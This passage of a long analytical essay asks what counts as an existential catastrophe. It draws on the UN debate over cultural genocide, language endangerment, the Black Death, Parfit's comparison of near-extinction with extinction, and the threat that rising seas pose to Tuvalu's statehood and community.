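A committee of seven governments shortened the list and gave cultural genocide its own article, which covered only bans on a group's language and attacks on institutions such as libraries, schools and places of worship. The Soviet delegate later alleged that the Americans had wanted a separate article because it would be easier to delete.

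The General Assembly's legal committee debated the article on cultural genocide on 25 October 1948, and Edward Luck reviews the record in Getty's *Cultural Genocide*. Denmark said that putting "both mass murders in gas chambers and the closing of libraries" in one treaty would show no sense of proportion. The United States thought cultural genocide did not shock the conscience of mankind to the same degree. Brazil, Peru and the Netherlands called the notion too new and vague, and a dozen states wanted to leave it to the UN's human rights bodies or to a separate treaty.

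Some delegates were more candid about their own countries. The Swedish delegate asked whether converting the Sámi to Christianity might expose Sweden to the charge. The Brazilian delegate said that a state might be justified in seeking some cultural uniformity, and the South African delegate warned against protecting customs such as cannibalism. On the other side, Pakistan's delegate spoke of 35 million people outside its borders who faced "cultural extinction", Egypt's delegate accused colonial powers of replacing old cultures with their own, and the delegates from Byelorussia and Czechoslovakia described what the Germans had destroyed.

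The committee deleted the article by 25 votes to 16, with 4 abstentions and 13 delegations absent. Lemkin did not fight the decision because he feared losing the whole treaty. An American delegate had asked how preventing a birth half an hour beforehand differed from abducting the baby half an hour afterwards, and Greece lobbied successfully to put the forcible transfer of children back in the treaty.

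Denmark's point is reasonable, and it resembles the one restrictive researchers make about the word "existential". But the states that said other bodies should deal with cultural genocide did very little about it for decades. A UN working group's 1993 draft of a declaration on Indigenous rights included a right not to suffer cultural genocide, but governments removed the phrase before the General Assembly adopted the declaration in 2007. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States still voted against it, though all four later changed their minds. This is some evidence for the inclusive side's fear that a harm gets less attention when it is denied the gravest label, although these governments had their own reasons to avoid the subject.

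Carstens thinks there is no longer a need to call the destruction of culture genocide. Courts now punish attacks on cultural heritage as war crimes and as persecution. In 2024 the International Criminal Court convicted a militant in a case that included damage to the historic sites of Timbuktu. Genocide is far harder to prove, and the International Court of Justice has found it only once, at Srebrenica. The argument is convincing for mosques and manuscripts, but these laws would have done much less for the Crow, whose greatest loss was their way of life.

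The term "cultural genocide" has returned outside the courts. Over more than a century, Canada took about 150,000 Indigenous children from their families and put them in residential schools. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission of Canada, in *Honouring the Truth, Reconciling for the Future* (2015), concluded that this was part of a policy best described as "cultural genocide", which it defined as destroying the "structures and practices that allow the group to continue as a group". Payam Akhavan (2016), in *Cultural genocide*, takes the adjective "cultural" as an implicit admission that the Commission was not using the legal term. In 2022 the Canadian House of Commons unanimously called the schools genocide, without the adjective.

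### What goes when a culture ends

Card sees the loss as a harm to the lives of a culture's members. The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka has a related view, that a culture gives people the options they choose among and their sense of why those options matter. Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, objected that people can build good lives out of pieces of many cultures and don't need an intact one of their own. Many people in large cities can do this, but a Crow warrior in 1890 had very few other lives open to him. But if a culture is valuable only for what it gives its members, the loss shrinks as their descendants find other ways to live well.

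Many people think something would be lost even then. Suppose the last speakers of a language gladly give it up, leave no record of it, and have grandchildren who never miss it. Anyone who still regrets its disappearance must think the language had value apart from what it did for its speakers. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that we have reason to preserve existing valuable things, even when we could replace them with something a little better. On this view, no number of new novels in English makes up for the end of Yiddish literature.

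The third possibility is that humanity loses part of its future when a culture dies. Lemkin thought so, and in 1946 he asked how much poorer the world would be if the peoples Germany had doomed had never produced Spinoza, Chopin or Tolstoy. Card would rather people mourned broken relationships than lost talents. But on Ord's definition, the end of a culture could be an existential catastrophe only if it meant a loss of future possibilities.

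### Language loss

Languages are easier to count than cultures, although the two do not always disappear together. *Global predictors of language endangerment and the future of linguistic diversity* (Bromham, Dinnage and colleagues, 2021) analysed 6,511 spoken languages, more than 90 per cent of the world's total. It classed 37 per cent as endangered, which means at least that their number of native speakers is falling. It projected that, unless people act to save them, more than 1,500 of the roughly 7,000 documented languages could disappear by 2100, about one every three weeks. Some earlier predictions put the loss as high as 90 per cent within a century, but on much weaker statistical grounds.

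Contact with other languages does not seem to endanger a language. Bromham and colleagues found that languages with more neighbours were on average less endangered, probably because people can learn a neighbour's language and keep their own. Endangerment was higher where there were more roads and where people spent longer at school. These are correlations, and the best model explained only 34 per cent of the variation in endangerment. It could not properly account for the effects of past massacres, of punishing people for speaking their language, or of taking children from their parents.

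Force and choice are hard to separate. Canadian teachers who beat children for speaking Cree were using force. Parents who speak Spanish to their children instead of Quechua, so that the children can get jobs in the city, have made a choice, but they didn't decide that the jobs would require Spanish. A reasonable test of whether a choice was free is whether people could have kept their language or customs without great hardship. Plenty Coups chose wisely when he took up farming, but he could not have kept the old customs without such hardship. Lemkin drew a similar line between peoples who fade away and peoples who are "murdered on the highway of world history".

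This distinction matters for blame and for the harm to the people involved. It matters less for humanity's potential, because a language that nobody speaks or has recorded is unavailable however it disappeared.

### Do lost cultures leave fewer futures?

The argument that genocide and the destruction of cultures count as existential catastrophes can start from Lear. If a culture is partly a set of concepts, destroying it removes certain futures and also people's ability to imagine them. No one can aim at what the Anishinaabe or the Crow might have become by 2500, since only people living inside those traditions could have worked it out. No one could rebuild the traditions from nothing either, because they came from centuries of particular events.

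The combined harm of these losses may also be greater than the individual losses added together. The cultures that disappear tend to be those least like the dominant ones, so the survivors become more alike. If only one way of life remained, people might never discover its mistakes, because they would have no others to compare it with. Caplan similarly argued that tyranny is more likely to last when there is no free country for comparison. If this is right, destroying cultures narrows the range of good futures and also makes humanity more likely to settle permanently on a bad one.

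The argument about lost futures concerns only cultures that end without heirs. The fact that cultures have always changed and died doesn't refute it, because change usually leaves heirs. Nobody grows up speaking Latin, for example, but it developed into French, Spanish, Italian and several other languages. The Beothuk language died out without descendants, and colonisation has made endings of that kind far more common.

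A stronger reply is that some practices deserve to end. European gentlemen once fought duels to defend their honour, and nobody today could "demand satisfaction", for much the same reason that nobody on the reservation could plant a coup-stick. Few people regret the end of duelling. Crow raids killed people too, and the Sioux and Blackfeet had no reason to want them to continue. So the disappearance of a kind of act can't be bad in itself. But European societies gave up duelling and kept nearly everything else, while the Crow lost the raids, the hunt, most of their land and their authority over their own children within about a generation. They might have given up war by themselves and developed something from the rest. That unknown future, rather than the raids, is part of humanity's potential.

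New cultures also arise. Deaf children in Nicaragua created a complete sign language after new schools brought them together in the late 1970s. Black Americans, whose ancestors had lost almost every tie to their own societies, created some of the most influential music in the world. Some losses are also reversible. Bromham and colleagues call a language without native speakers "sleeping", the term many in such communities prefer, and the Miami people of the American Midwest have been relearning theirs from old records since the 1990s. This reply is strong on the timescales Ord has in mind, because Latin took only about a thousand years to break up into separate languages and humanity may have millions. But such divergence may no longer be possible when everyone is in constant contact, since the speakers of Latin drifted apart partly because they stopped hearing each other.

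How much these losses reduce humanity's potential depends on what we mean by potential. If it means the best future humanity could reach, losing one culture hardly matters unless that future depended on it. If it means the whole range of good futures, every culture that ends without heirs permanently narrows that range. Even in the second sense, the end of the old Crow life removed only a small part of the range, and the loss of 1,500 languages would leave more than 5,000. Neither loss comes near Ord's requirement that most of our potential be gone. A single world culture that had absorbed all the others and could no longer produce new ones might well meet that requirement, even if everyone had joined willingly.

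## The Black Death and a war that kills 99 per cent of people

The Black Death killed roughly two in five Europeans between 1347 and 1352, but Europe's languages, kingdoms and Church survived. The Crow, by contrast, lost their way of life, though many of them lived on. Nobody intended the plague, so it was not a genocide, and an inclusive definition of existential catastrophe could cover it only by counting the death of a large part of a population as one.

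### How many people died

The plague reached Messina in Sicily in October 1347, aboard Genoese ships from the Crimea. Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2020), in *The Economic Impact of the Black Death*, put the population-weighted average death rate across 274 places in Europe at about 40 per cent. Italy lost around half its people and England about 55 per cent, while the Low Countries, central Europe and Portugal lost between 20 and 35 per cent. Asimov Press cites higher estimates for Europe from two historians, 51 to 58 per cent from John Aberth and more than 60 per cent from Ole Benedictow.

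Most of this evidence comes from tax, church and court records, which are best for the more urban parts of western Europe, and historians have often assumed that other regions fared the same. *Palaeoecological data indicates land-use changes across Europe linked to spatial heterogeneity* (Izdebski, Guzowski and colleagues, 2022) tested this assumption with pollen from 261 lakes and wetlands in 19 countries. Growing grain takes labour, so if half the people of a region had died, the sediment should contain less grain pollen afterwards. Grain pollen did fall in parts of Scandinavia, France, western Germany, Greece and central Italy, but in much of central and eastern Europe, Ireland and Iberia, farming held steady or expanded. These results make it hard to believe that the plague killed half the people everywhere, although pollen cannot give a count of the dead, and the team had too few sites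 in central and northern England and the Low Countries to include them.

The worldwide toll of the Black Death is largely guesswork. *What was the deadliest natural catastrophe?* (Fabiano, 2023) estimates that it killed about 10 per cent of humanity. The estimate counts a third of Europeans, who made up 5.5 per cent of the world's people, and adds 1.5 per cent for a similar death rate in the Middle East and North Africa. The other 3 per cent assumes that China suffered half as badly as Europe, although historians disagree about whether the Black Death reached China at all. Another review that Fabiano cites gives a range of 5 to 15 per cent.

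### What survived

Populations took a long time to recover, partly because the plague kept returning until the early eighteenth century. Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2022) found in *Pandemics and Cities* that European cities regained their earlier size within two centuries on average, with ports and river towns growing fastest. London may have made up its first losses within a decade, while Winchester never did. Smithsonian Magazine reported that the amount of broken pottery found in excavations suggested many English settlements were still 35 to 55 per cent below their old population well into the sixteenth century.

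Institutions held up much better. The plague killed people but left buildings, fields and livestock intact. Crops rotted and building stopped, and in England output per person fell by 6 per cent in a year. But the English crown could still cap wages in 1349, and France did the same in 1351. By 1355 the two kingdoms were seriously at war again. According to Jedwab and colleagues, over the following century or so serfdom declined in western Europe, states grew stronger and the Church lost some of its authority. The evidence about knowledge is less systematic, but Prague, Kraków, Vienna and Heidelberg all acquired universities within forty years of 1348, so there were evidently still scholars to teach in them.

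The main exception was the Jews. Townspeople blamed them for the disease. At least 363 cities had Jewish communities just before the plague, and about half of those cities killed or expelled them. In Strasbourg the citizens burned hundreds of Jews in February 1349, before the plague had arrived. Jedwab and colleagues report that the cities with the most plague deaths were less likely to attack their Jews, perhaps because those cities had a greater need for Jewish skills and credit. Europe survived the plague, but the persecution that came with it destroyed many of these communities. Many survivors moved east to Poland, where their descendants built the Yiddish-speaking society that the Germans later destroyed.

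### Why restrictive authors leave it out

Under Bostrom's and Ord's definitions, the Black Death was not an existential catastrophe because people recovered from it. If the same number of deaths had left humanity permanently unable to rebuild, it would have been one. The classification therefore depends on what happened after 1352.

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), anyone who calls a collapse permanent must say which capacities society lost, what would count as restoring them, and why the survivors could never do so. Evidence of a long disruption is not enough. Recovery also need not bring back the old institutions. Europe recovered from the Black Death even though it became in some ways a different society, with far fewer serfs in the west.

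Humanity was also safe because the plague never reached the Americas or Australia. Even if it had killed everyone in Europe, Asia and Africa, people would have lived on elsewhere. But no European knew that in 1349. Agnolo di Tura, a chronicler in Siena who buried five of his children, wrote that so many had died that everyone believed it was the end of the world.

This creates a problem for Bostrom, who thinks there were probably no significant existential risks before the mid-twentieth century, apart from the rare chance of a large asteroid or comet. He judges risk by what people knew at the time, and by that standard the Black Death was arguably an existential risk for anyone who had watched half a city die and could not tell where the disease would stop. He could reply that di Tura's neighbours were relying on religious expectation, and some were, but they could also see how many people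 had died. A restrictive author would be more consistent in saying that the Black Death was an existential risk, as far as its victims could judge, but did not become an existential catastrophe.

### Peace, a war that kills 99 per cent, and a war that kills everyone

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and one that kills everyone. Everyone agrees that each outcome is worse than the one before. Parfit expected most people to think the greater difference was between peace and the 99 per cent war, but he thought the difference between that war and extinction was much greater.

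Parfit was writing during the Cold War, when people argued over whether it would be better to be "red or dead". McMahan (1986) objected that this slogan left out everyone in other countries and, perhaps more importantly, every later generation. Parfit similarly thought extinction would be much worse than a war that killed 99 per cent of people, because nearly all of human history may still lie ahead if a few people survive. Rendall cites one estimate that extinction would be "something like a million times worse".

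Today a war that killed 99 per cent of people would kill about 8.2 billion and leave some 83 million alive. Killing the survivors would add about 1 per cent to the death toll. Parfit's claim that this second step would be the greater loss is therefore true only if the lost future outweighs the difference in deaths. Showing that it does requires several premises.

Parfit's most neglected assumption is about recovery. Let V be the value of the future that would follow peace, and p the share of it we could expect to keep after the 99 per cent war. Let D be the harm done directly by killing the first 99 per cent, and d the harm of killing the rest. Then the gap between peace and the 99 per cent war is D + (1 − p)V, while the gap between that war and extinction is d + pV. If V is vastly larger than D and d, as Parfit believed, the second gap is greater only if p is more than a half. Someone who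 cares about future people exactly as much as Parfit did, but thinks the survivors would probably never rebuild, should therefore disagree with him about which gap is greater, because on their view the 99 per cent war would already destroy most of humanity's potential.

The value of p also depends on what makes the future valuable. Those 83 million survivors might eventually repopulate the world, but they would preserve only some of its languages and traditions. Lemkin thought that nobody could replace what a lost people would have made, so p would be lower for him than for someone who counts only happy lives.

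### People who would never be born

Parfit's conclusion also depends on the assumptions that the future would be good on the whole and that its loss would be bad even though nobody would be there to miss it. Narveson and many other philosophers reject the second assumption, usually because they think an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. On this view, the first 8.2 billion deaths matter far more than the last 83 million, and extinction is only somewhat worse than near-extinction.

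Parfit's defenders answer these critics with the case of unhappy lives. Nearly everyone thinks it would be wrong to create a child who would know only agony, so the quality of a possible life seems to matter before anyone is living it. Anyone who counts possible misery but not possible happiness has to explain the difference. Parfit raised another objection, now called the non-identity problem. If we exhaust the soil, different couples will meet and different children will be born, so the people who go hungry in two hundred years would never have existed under a better policy. A strict version of the critics' view implies that we have done nothing bad to them, provided their lives are worth living. Some philosophers compromise and say that merely possible people count for less than actual ones. But if the future is long enough, even a small weight would bring back Parfit's conclusion.

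One can also agree with Parfit without counting the unborn as victims. He mentioned people who care most about the sciences, the arts and moral progress, all of which would end when the last people died. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler has argued that much of what we do now, from cancer research to raising children, would seem pointless if we knew that humanity was about to end. On this view, living people have a stake in the survival of the species, though it is harder to conclude that the loss would be a million times greater.

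This argument also matters to the inclusive side, because one of its best points is that genocide deprives a people of an open-ended future. If people who are never born lose nothing, then neither do the millions of Jews who might have been alive today without the Holocaust. An inclusive author who follows Narveson has to rest the case on what the victims suffered and the broken relationships that Card describes, or on the value of the culture itself. Counting the missing descendants as a loss means accepting the premise that makes human extinction so much worse than anything else.

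### Asking the public

Philosophers had often cited Parfit's prediction, but nobody had tested it, according to *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, Practical Ethics, 2019). The researchers asked members of the public to rank no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people and a catastrophe that kills everyone. They used 80 per cent instead of 99 to make recovery more plausible, and did not mention nuclear war. Participants who ranked the outcomes in the expected order then said whether the gap between the first two or the last two was greater.

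The researchers assigned each of the 1,251 people in the main British sample to one of five versions of the question. One group read the plain version. In a second version, the catastrophe killed zebras instead of people, and in a third, it made people sterile instead of killing them. A fourth group read a reminder that humanity could recover from losing 80 per cent of people and go on to a long future. The fifth group read that a very long and much happier future would follow unless everyone died. Schubert and colleagues repeated the experiment with 855 Americans, and used two of the versions with 196 Oxford students and with 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. The table gives the percentage who thought the step from 80 per cent to everyone was the greater.

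| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | Existential risk supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23 | 19 | 37 | 86 |
| Zebras | 44 | 35 | – | – |
| Sterility | 47 | 29 | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50 | 39 | – | – |
| Very good future | 77 | 67 | 77 | 95 |

Parfit was right about most people. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and neglect the long term unless someone mentions it. The results for zebras and sterility support the claim that people focus on the victims, although the effect of sterility was not statistically significant among the Americans.

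The part about neglect is less certain. The plain version did not specify whether the survivors would recover, and anyone who assumed they wouldn't had a good reason to think the first 80 per cent mattered more. The reminder drew attention to the future, but it also included the information that recovery was possible, so it may have changed people's beliefs about the facts. Even with the reminder, half of the British group and most of the Americans disagreed with Parfit, perhaps because they have different values. The experiment is also of little help in understanding views on genocide, because in every version the victims were a share of all humans or all zebras. It would be interesting to know how people compare killing 80 per cent of a small nation with killing all of it.

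Only the team itself seems to have repeated the comparison, using American and student samples. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) asked a simpler question and found that between 66 and 70 per cent of people in two American samples and one Chinese sample thought extinction within about a century would be bad, somewhat fewer than the 78 per cent of Americans in the 2019 research. The loss of all human progress was among the reasons they endorsed most strongly. In a related project, *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues) found that people preferred a small population that lasted a very long time to a larger one that ended sooner. Many people therefore seem to value the continuation of humanity for its own sake, even if they don't give it the weight that Parfit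 did.

### Would the survivors rebuild?

In some of the most detailed work on this, published on the EA Forum, the researcher Luisa Rodriguez considered whether a collapse of civilisation would lead to extinction within about a generation. She thought this exceedingly unlikely if half of humanity died and the infrastructure survived, and very unlikely if 90 per cent died, with heavy damage and a nuclear winter. She called extinction "fairly unlikely" even if 99.99 per cent died, leaving about 800,000 people. Parfit's war, which kills 99 per cent, falls between the last two cases.

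Survivors would at first live on stored food, which would give them time to learn to farm and fish. Between one and two billion people are already subsistence farmers. Survivors would also be scattered, so a drought that killed one group would leave others alive. Rodriguez imagines eight million survivors in 800 groups of 10,000, each with a 99 per cent chance of dying out. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that all die out is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about one in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000, it rises to 45 per cent, though she doubts that groups so large would be so fragile. These figures are too optimistic, because a nuclear winter or a new disease could strike most groups at once. She relied partly on popular books and interviews with experts, and describes the work as a first step.

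The evidence that survivors could rebuild an industrial civilisation is much weaker than the evidence that they could stay alive. Farming began independently in several parts of the world, which suggests that people would invent it again if they had to. The Industrial Revolution happened only once, and it used easily mined coal that people have since burned. *Population After a Catastrophe*, a forum discussion, includes the argument that a surviving pre-industrial population might never industrialise again and would eventually die out. One commenter asked why the death of 90 per cent of people should leave a pre-industrial world, since industry would presumably survive in some places. William MacAskill thought that civilisation would probably recover even from losing 99 per cent of people, though he worried about the depleted coal.

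Computer models have not settled whether civilisation would recover from a collapse. Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, simulated ten possible futures over a thousand years, in which civilisation was active for between 38 and 100 per cent of the time. But every collapse in their model ends after a set delay, usually 20 to 100 years, when the civilisation regains a fixed share of its resources. They acknowledge that these values are assumed rather than observed. The model can show how much the speed and extent of recovery matter, but it cannot test whether recovery would happen, because the equations guarantee it.

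The Black Death is better evidence, but mostly about the effects of smaller losses. Medieval villages grew their own food, and the survivors of the plague had more land each, which eventually raised wages in many places. A modern economy depends much more on trade between specialists, and Jedwab and colleagues found signs that the loss of trade slowed recovery even in the fourteenth century. A nuclear war would also destroy the buildings and machinery that the plague left standing, but its survivors would have books, scrap metal and the germ theory of disease. On the present evidence, extinction after a 99 per cent war looks unlikely, and a return to industry looks more likely than not, though nobody should be very confident of it. For Parfit's comparison to hold, p has to be roughly in this range.

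### Could a share of deaths mark the line?

Defining an existential catastrophe by its death toll, such as half of humanity, would avoid such predictions. Researchers define global catastrophic risks in a similar way. *Extinction of the human species* notes that the Global Challenges Foundation has used a threshold of 10 per cent of the world's population. The Black Death may or may not meet that threshold, depending on what one assumes about China.

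A threshold can be arbitrary and still useful, as the minimum driving age is, but no threshold based on the share of people killed would capture what either side cares about, because a permanent world tyranny or the destruction of a small people could happen without very many deaths. Anyone setting a threshold would also have to specify which population it applies to. The Black Death killed perhaps a tenth of humanity and two-fifths of Europeans, and about 60 per cent of the people of Florence.

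Humanity may also have recovered from a far worse decline. Genetic evidence reviewed by Fabiano suggests that tens of thousands of years ago, the breeding population outside Africa fell by between 40 and 90 per cent. Some researchers attribute the decline to the eruption of the Toba volcano, but others dispute this. It may have lasted hundreds of generations, so these percentages are not comparable to a death toll.

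Rodriguez's best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. The threshold depends on whether the survivors are close enough to find each other and what has happened to the climate. It also applies only to extinction. Ord's requirement that the greater part of our potential be gone is no more exact, but it is a better test of existential catastrophe because it covers other ways of losing that potential.

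### Learning from disasters

Bostrom lists the "black plague" among the disasters from which people learned by trial and error. The plague shows how slow this can be. In 1348 people held religious processions that may have spread the disease. The port of Ragusa, now Dubrovnik, introduced the first quarantine in 1377, thirty years after the first outbreak, and scientists did not identify the bacterium until 1894. Europeans could learn only because the plague left most of them alive and kept coming back.

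Smaller disasters can teach us something about larger ones. Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, found in archaeological records that populations which had declined more frequently withstood later declines better and recovered faster. But such records can also mislead, because anyone who studies past disasters belongs to a species that survived all of them. They would find that humanity had always recovered, whether it was robust or merely lucky.

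Bostrom is right that extinction rules out trial and error, but this doesn't separate extinction from other catastrophes as sharply as he suggests. The survivors of a war that killed 99 per cent of people might learn a great deal about preventing the next one. But nobody would choose to learn that way, even if civilisation were guaranteed to recover, so the case for acting before the first disaster also applies to catastrophes far short of extinction.

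## Island states losing their land to the sea

The rising sea could end a country without killing many of its people. Tuvalu, a Polynesian state of nine low coral islands about halfway between Hawaii and Australia, has 26 square kilometres of land and an estimated 9,420 people (Bedford 2026, *Tuvalu's national labour migration policy ten years on*). Nearly all of them could move abroad before the islands became uninhabitable. Pacific governments call this an existential threat, and other governments have adopted the phrase, so officials already use "existential" in something like its inclusive sense in this context.

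### What the sea threatens

The average sea level has risen by 4.75 millimetres a year since 2012, according to the United Nations' *Challenges related to Sea-level Rise and ways and approaches to address them* (2026). By 2100 it will probably be 28 to 55 centimetres higher than around 2005 if emissions fall very fast, and 63 to 101 centimetres higher if they stay very high. If the West Antarctic ice sheet becomes unstable, the rise could approach two metres, though scientists think this unlikely. Most people in the Pacific island states live within five kilometres of the coast, and the land averages only one to two metres above sea level.

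Sixty centimetres of water would not cover most of that land, but an atoll can become uninhabitable long before it goes under. Rain soaks into the ground and forms a thin layer of fresh water on top of the denser seawater. Waves that wash over the island make this layer salty, and if floods come too often, rain cannot restore it between them. A team led by Curt Storlazzi of the United States Geological Survey estimated in 2018 that most atolls could lose their drinkable groundwater by about mid-century.

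Tuvalu may last longer than the phrase "sinking islands" suggests. The geographer Paul Kench and his colleagues compared old aerial photographs with satellite images and found that its land area grew by 2.9 per cent between 1971 and 2014, because waves deposit sand and broken coral as well as eroding the shore. Nobody knows whether this can keep pace if the sea rises faster. The government has also built 15.3 hectares of raised ground on the main island, Funafuti, and is working on another ten, as Prime Minister Feleti Teo told the UN in a speech reported in Global Issues' *Tuvalu urges decisive global action as rising seas threaten its future* (2026). Together, the two areas equal about 1 per cent of the country's land.

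Kiribati, with about 120,000 people, and the Marshall Islands face much the same danger. The population of the Marshall Islands fell by a fifth in the ten years before the 2021 census, to about 42,000, mostly because people moved to the United States, mainly for jobs, schools and hospitals. This shows that an island society can shrink quickly without any disaster.

Many island families bury their dead beside their houses, and those who emigrate would have to leave the graves behind. In the Marshall Islands, the sea has already washed graves open. Emigrants can keep their language more easily. In 1947 people from the Tuvaluan island of Vaitupu began to settle on Kioa, an island they had bought in Fiji, and their descendants still speak Tuvaluan. But the settlers on Kioa had their own land and a home island to visit. Families scattered through the suburbs of Brisbane and Auckland would have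 neither, and their grandchildren might well grow up speaking only English.

### Whose existence do officials mean?

At the first high-level UN meeting on sea-level rise, in September 2024, Teo said that the existential threat to Tuvalu was "not of our making" but "will remake us". According to the UN record, he then spoke of lost livelihoods, families moving away and the loss of heritage. He evidently meant a threat to Tuvalu's existence as a community. In his September 2026 speech he emphasized the state more, insisting that Tuvalu's nationhood was "not negotiable".

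PINA's *Leaders take their pleas for stronger and more urgent action* quotes Fiji's deputy speaker, Lenora Qereqeretabua, as saying "this is our very existence" on behalf of people whose homes, fisheries and stories the sea is flooding. Fiji has mountains and will survive as a state, so she can only have meant the existence of particular communities and their ways of life.

The International Court of Justice used the word "existential" far more broadly. In July 2025 it gave a non-binding advisory opinion on states' climate obligations under international law. According to UNRIC's *Climate*, the court's president, Yuji Iwasawa, called climate change an "urgent and existential threat". Near the end of the opinion, *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025), the judges describe climate change as "an existential problem of planetary proportions" that "imperils all forms of life".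 This is even broader than Bostrom's definition, since it covers every living thing. Read literally, it also goes well beyond the evidence, because no serious projection shows warming wiping out all life. The judges probably meant that living things everywhere would suffer.

Officials therefore use "existential" for threats to a village, a people, a state and the whole living world, often without saying which they mean. The 2024 meeting's title referred only to "the existential threats posed by sea level rise". This vagueness may help in diplomacy, since governments that disagree about what is in danger can still attend the same meeting, but it would not work in research.

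### A state without land

Lawyers usually require a state to have a territory, a permanent population and a government. An island state that lost its land might therefore lose its seat at the UN and its rights to the surrounding waters, which provide much of its government's revenue. Tuvalu controls about 750,000 square kilometres of ocean and sells foreign fleets the right to fish there. *World Leaders Approve First UN Declaration On Sea Level Rise* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Kiribati covers 3.5 million square kilometres, of which 0.02 per cent is land.

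The court addressed this in a single sentence, which says that once a state exists, the disappearance of one of its elements "would not necessarily entail the loss of its statehood". An article on Verfassungsblog gives two readings. The judges may only have been repeating the familiar point that states survive upheavals such as occupation or the collapse of a government. Or they may have accepted that a state can exist with no land at all, which would be a remarkable change. Judge Peter Tomka wrote separately that the loss of a state's land "would tend to result in the demise" of the state, as quoted in Völkerrechtsblog's *The ICJ's historic nod to self-determination and climate change impacts*.

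The UN General Assembly went further in May 2026, affirming "the continuity of statehood in the face of sea level rise" in a resolution that welcomed the opinion. The vote was 141 to 8, with 28 abstentions. IISD's *UN initiates follow up to ICJ opinion on climate change* reports that the United States voted against the resolution, objecting that it treated the court's non-binding conclusions as obligations. Britain voted in favour but said the resolution only reflected the opinion and did not develop it.

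In September governments approved a separate declaration on sea-level rise without a vote, and the Assembly endorsed it on 12 October. Governments agreed to presume that states losing land will keep their statehood and UN membership, and that these states can keep their maritime zones. But Anderson notes that the declaration isn't binding and provides no new money. In EJIL: Talk!'s *The UN Declaration on Sea Level Rise* (2026), the lawyer Matthias Nouvet points out two other weaknesses. The declaration only encourages states to co-operate on sea-level rise, although the court had found that they have a legal duty to do so. It also leaves out that humans are causing the rise.

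Nobody has settled where the people of a submerged state would live or where its government would sit. In the earlier cases, a people survived the end of its society or of its political independence. In Tuvalu, the state could instead outlast the society on the islands, keeping its flag, its UN vote and its income from tuna. The governments' legal success protects the state, but only indirectly protects the community that Teo described in 2024.

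### The Falepili Union

Australia and Tuvalu signed a treaty in November 2023 that took effect in August 2024. In DFAT's *Treaty text Falepili Union*, the two governments undertake to work together against "the existential threat posed by climate change". They don't specify whose existence is threatened, but in the next paragraph they recognise that Tuvalu's statehood and sovereignty "will continue" regardless of sea-level rise, and that its people wish to go on living on their islands where possible.

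Whimp argues in *An Unthinkable Question* that this was less novel than the newspapers made it sound, because Tuvalu had already been preparing for it in its own laws. Earlier in 2023 it had amended its constitution to declare that the state would exist in perpetuity despite climate change, and the treaty added another country's agreement.

Australia also agreed to let Tuvaluans live, work and study there, with access to schools, health care and some income support. It offers up to 280 visas a year by ballot. Devpolicy Blog's *The first Falepili Union visa ballot* (2025) reports that applicants need no job offer, face no age limit and pay only 25 Australian dollars to enter, and that winners keep the visa if they delay moving.

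The first ballot, in 2025, drew 8,750 registrations. NDTV's *Over 80% Of Citizens From This Pacific Nation Want To Move* compared this with a population of 10,643 and reported that 82 per cent had applied. Bedford's lower population estimate would make it 93 per cent. Both percentages are misleading because the total includes family members and, as the Tuvaluan minister Simon Kofe explains in AAP's *Tuvalu downplays claims its citizens want out*, citizens living abroad could also enter. Registering also doesn't prove that someone wants to leave, since a cheap visa that people can hold in reserve is worth having even for someone who hopes to stay.

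By April 2026 just over 100 people had moved to Australia, according to PINA's *Tuvaluans get second shot at Australia visa under Falepili pathway* (2026). A second ballot for another 280 places ran from 1 May to 1 June. At 280 people a year, it would take 34 years for 9,420 people to leave, even with no births or returns. That is slow enough for the community to adapt, but departures on this scale could still empty a small island's schools. An article on the Devpolicy Blog argues that Australia must consider both this risk and the chance that visas will replace emissions cuts.

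Tuvalu gave up some of its independence in exchange for the treaty. It must get Australia's agreement to any security or defence arrangement with another state, and the treaty defines these broadly enough to include policing, ports, telecommunications and energy. Australia, which worries about Chinese influence in the Pacific, strongly wanted this clause. Either side can also end the treaty on twelve months' notice. Australia would find it awkward to stop recognising a state it had promised to recognise for ever, but it could close the migration route within a year.

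### What calling a threat existential does

The Copenhagen School, a group of international relations scholars, has a theory of why governments talk like this, set out by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. They treat security as something people do with words. A speaker declares that something threatens the existence of an object, such as a state or a nation. The speaker then argues that ordinary politics is too slow and claims the right to exceptional measures, such as secrecy, conscription or the suspension of normal rules. The issue becomes one of security only if the audience accepts this.

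On this account, a threat is always existential *to* something, as in the relative definition discussed for the Holocaust, and what counts as survival depends on what is threatened. A state survives as long as it remains sovereign, and a nation as long as its members can still recognise themselves as "us". This distinguishes the two things at risk in Tuvalu, the state and the nation, better than most official documents do. But the theory does not provide a way to judge whether a threat is real, and Buzan and his colleagues did not intend it to.

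They also thought the size of the object matters. A single person seldom persuades others to suspend the rules on his behalf, and humankind has rarely inspired enough loyalty. Appeals on behalf of states and nations have worked best. If that is right, Teo has an easier case to make than Bostrom, even though the humankind Bostrom wants to protect includes Teo's nation.

The theory fits the islands imperfectly, because it mostly describes governments that want more freedom to act. Tuvalu has no army and cannot close a coal mine in another country, so it depends on other states to take exceptional measures. Before the court, El Salvador and the Comoros appealed to the "fundamental right of every State to survival", according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Concluding the Normative Synergy on State Continuity*. The phrase comes from the court's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, in which the judges could not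 decide whether a state might lawfully use them when its survival was at stake. The Dominican Republic drew the milder conclusion that other states must keep their promises to cut emissions. The judges did not take up the argument in 2025.

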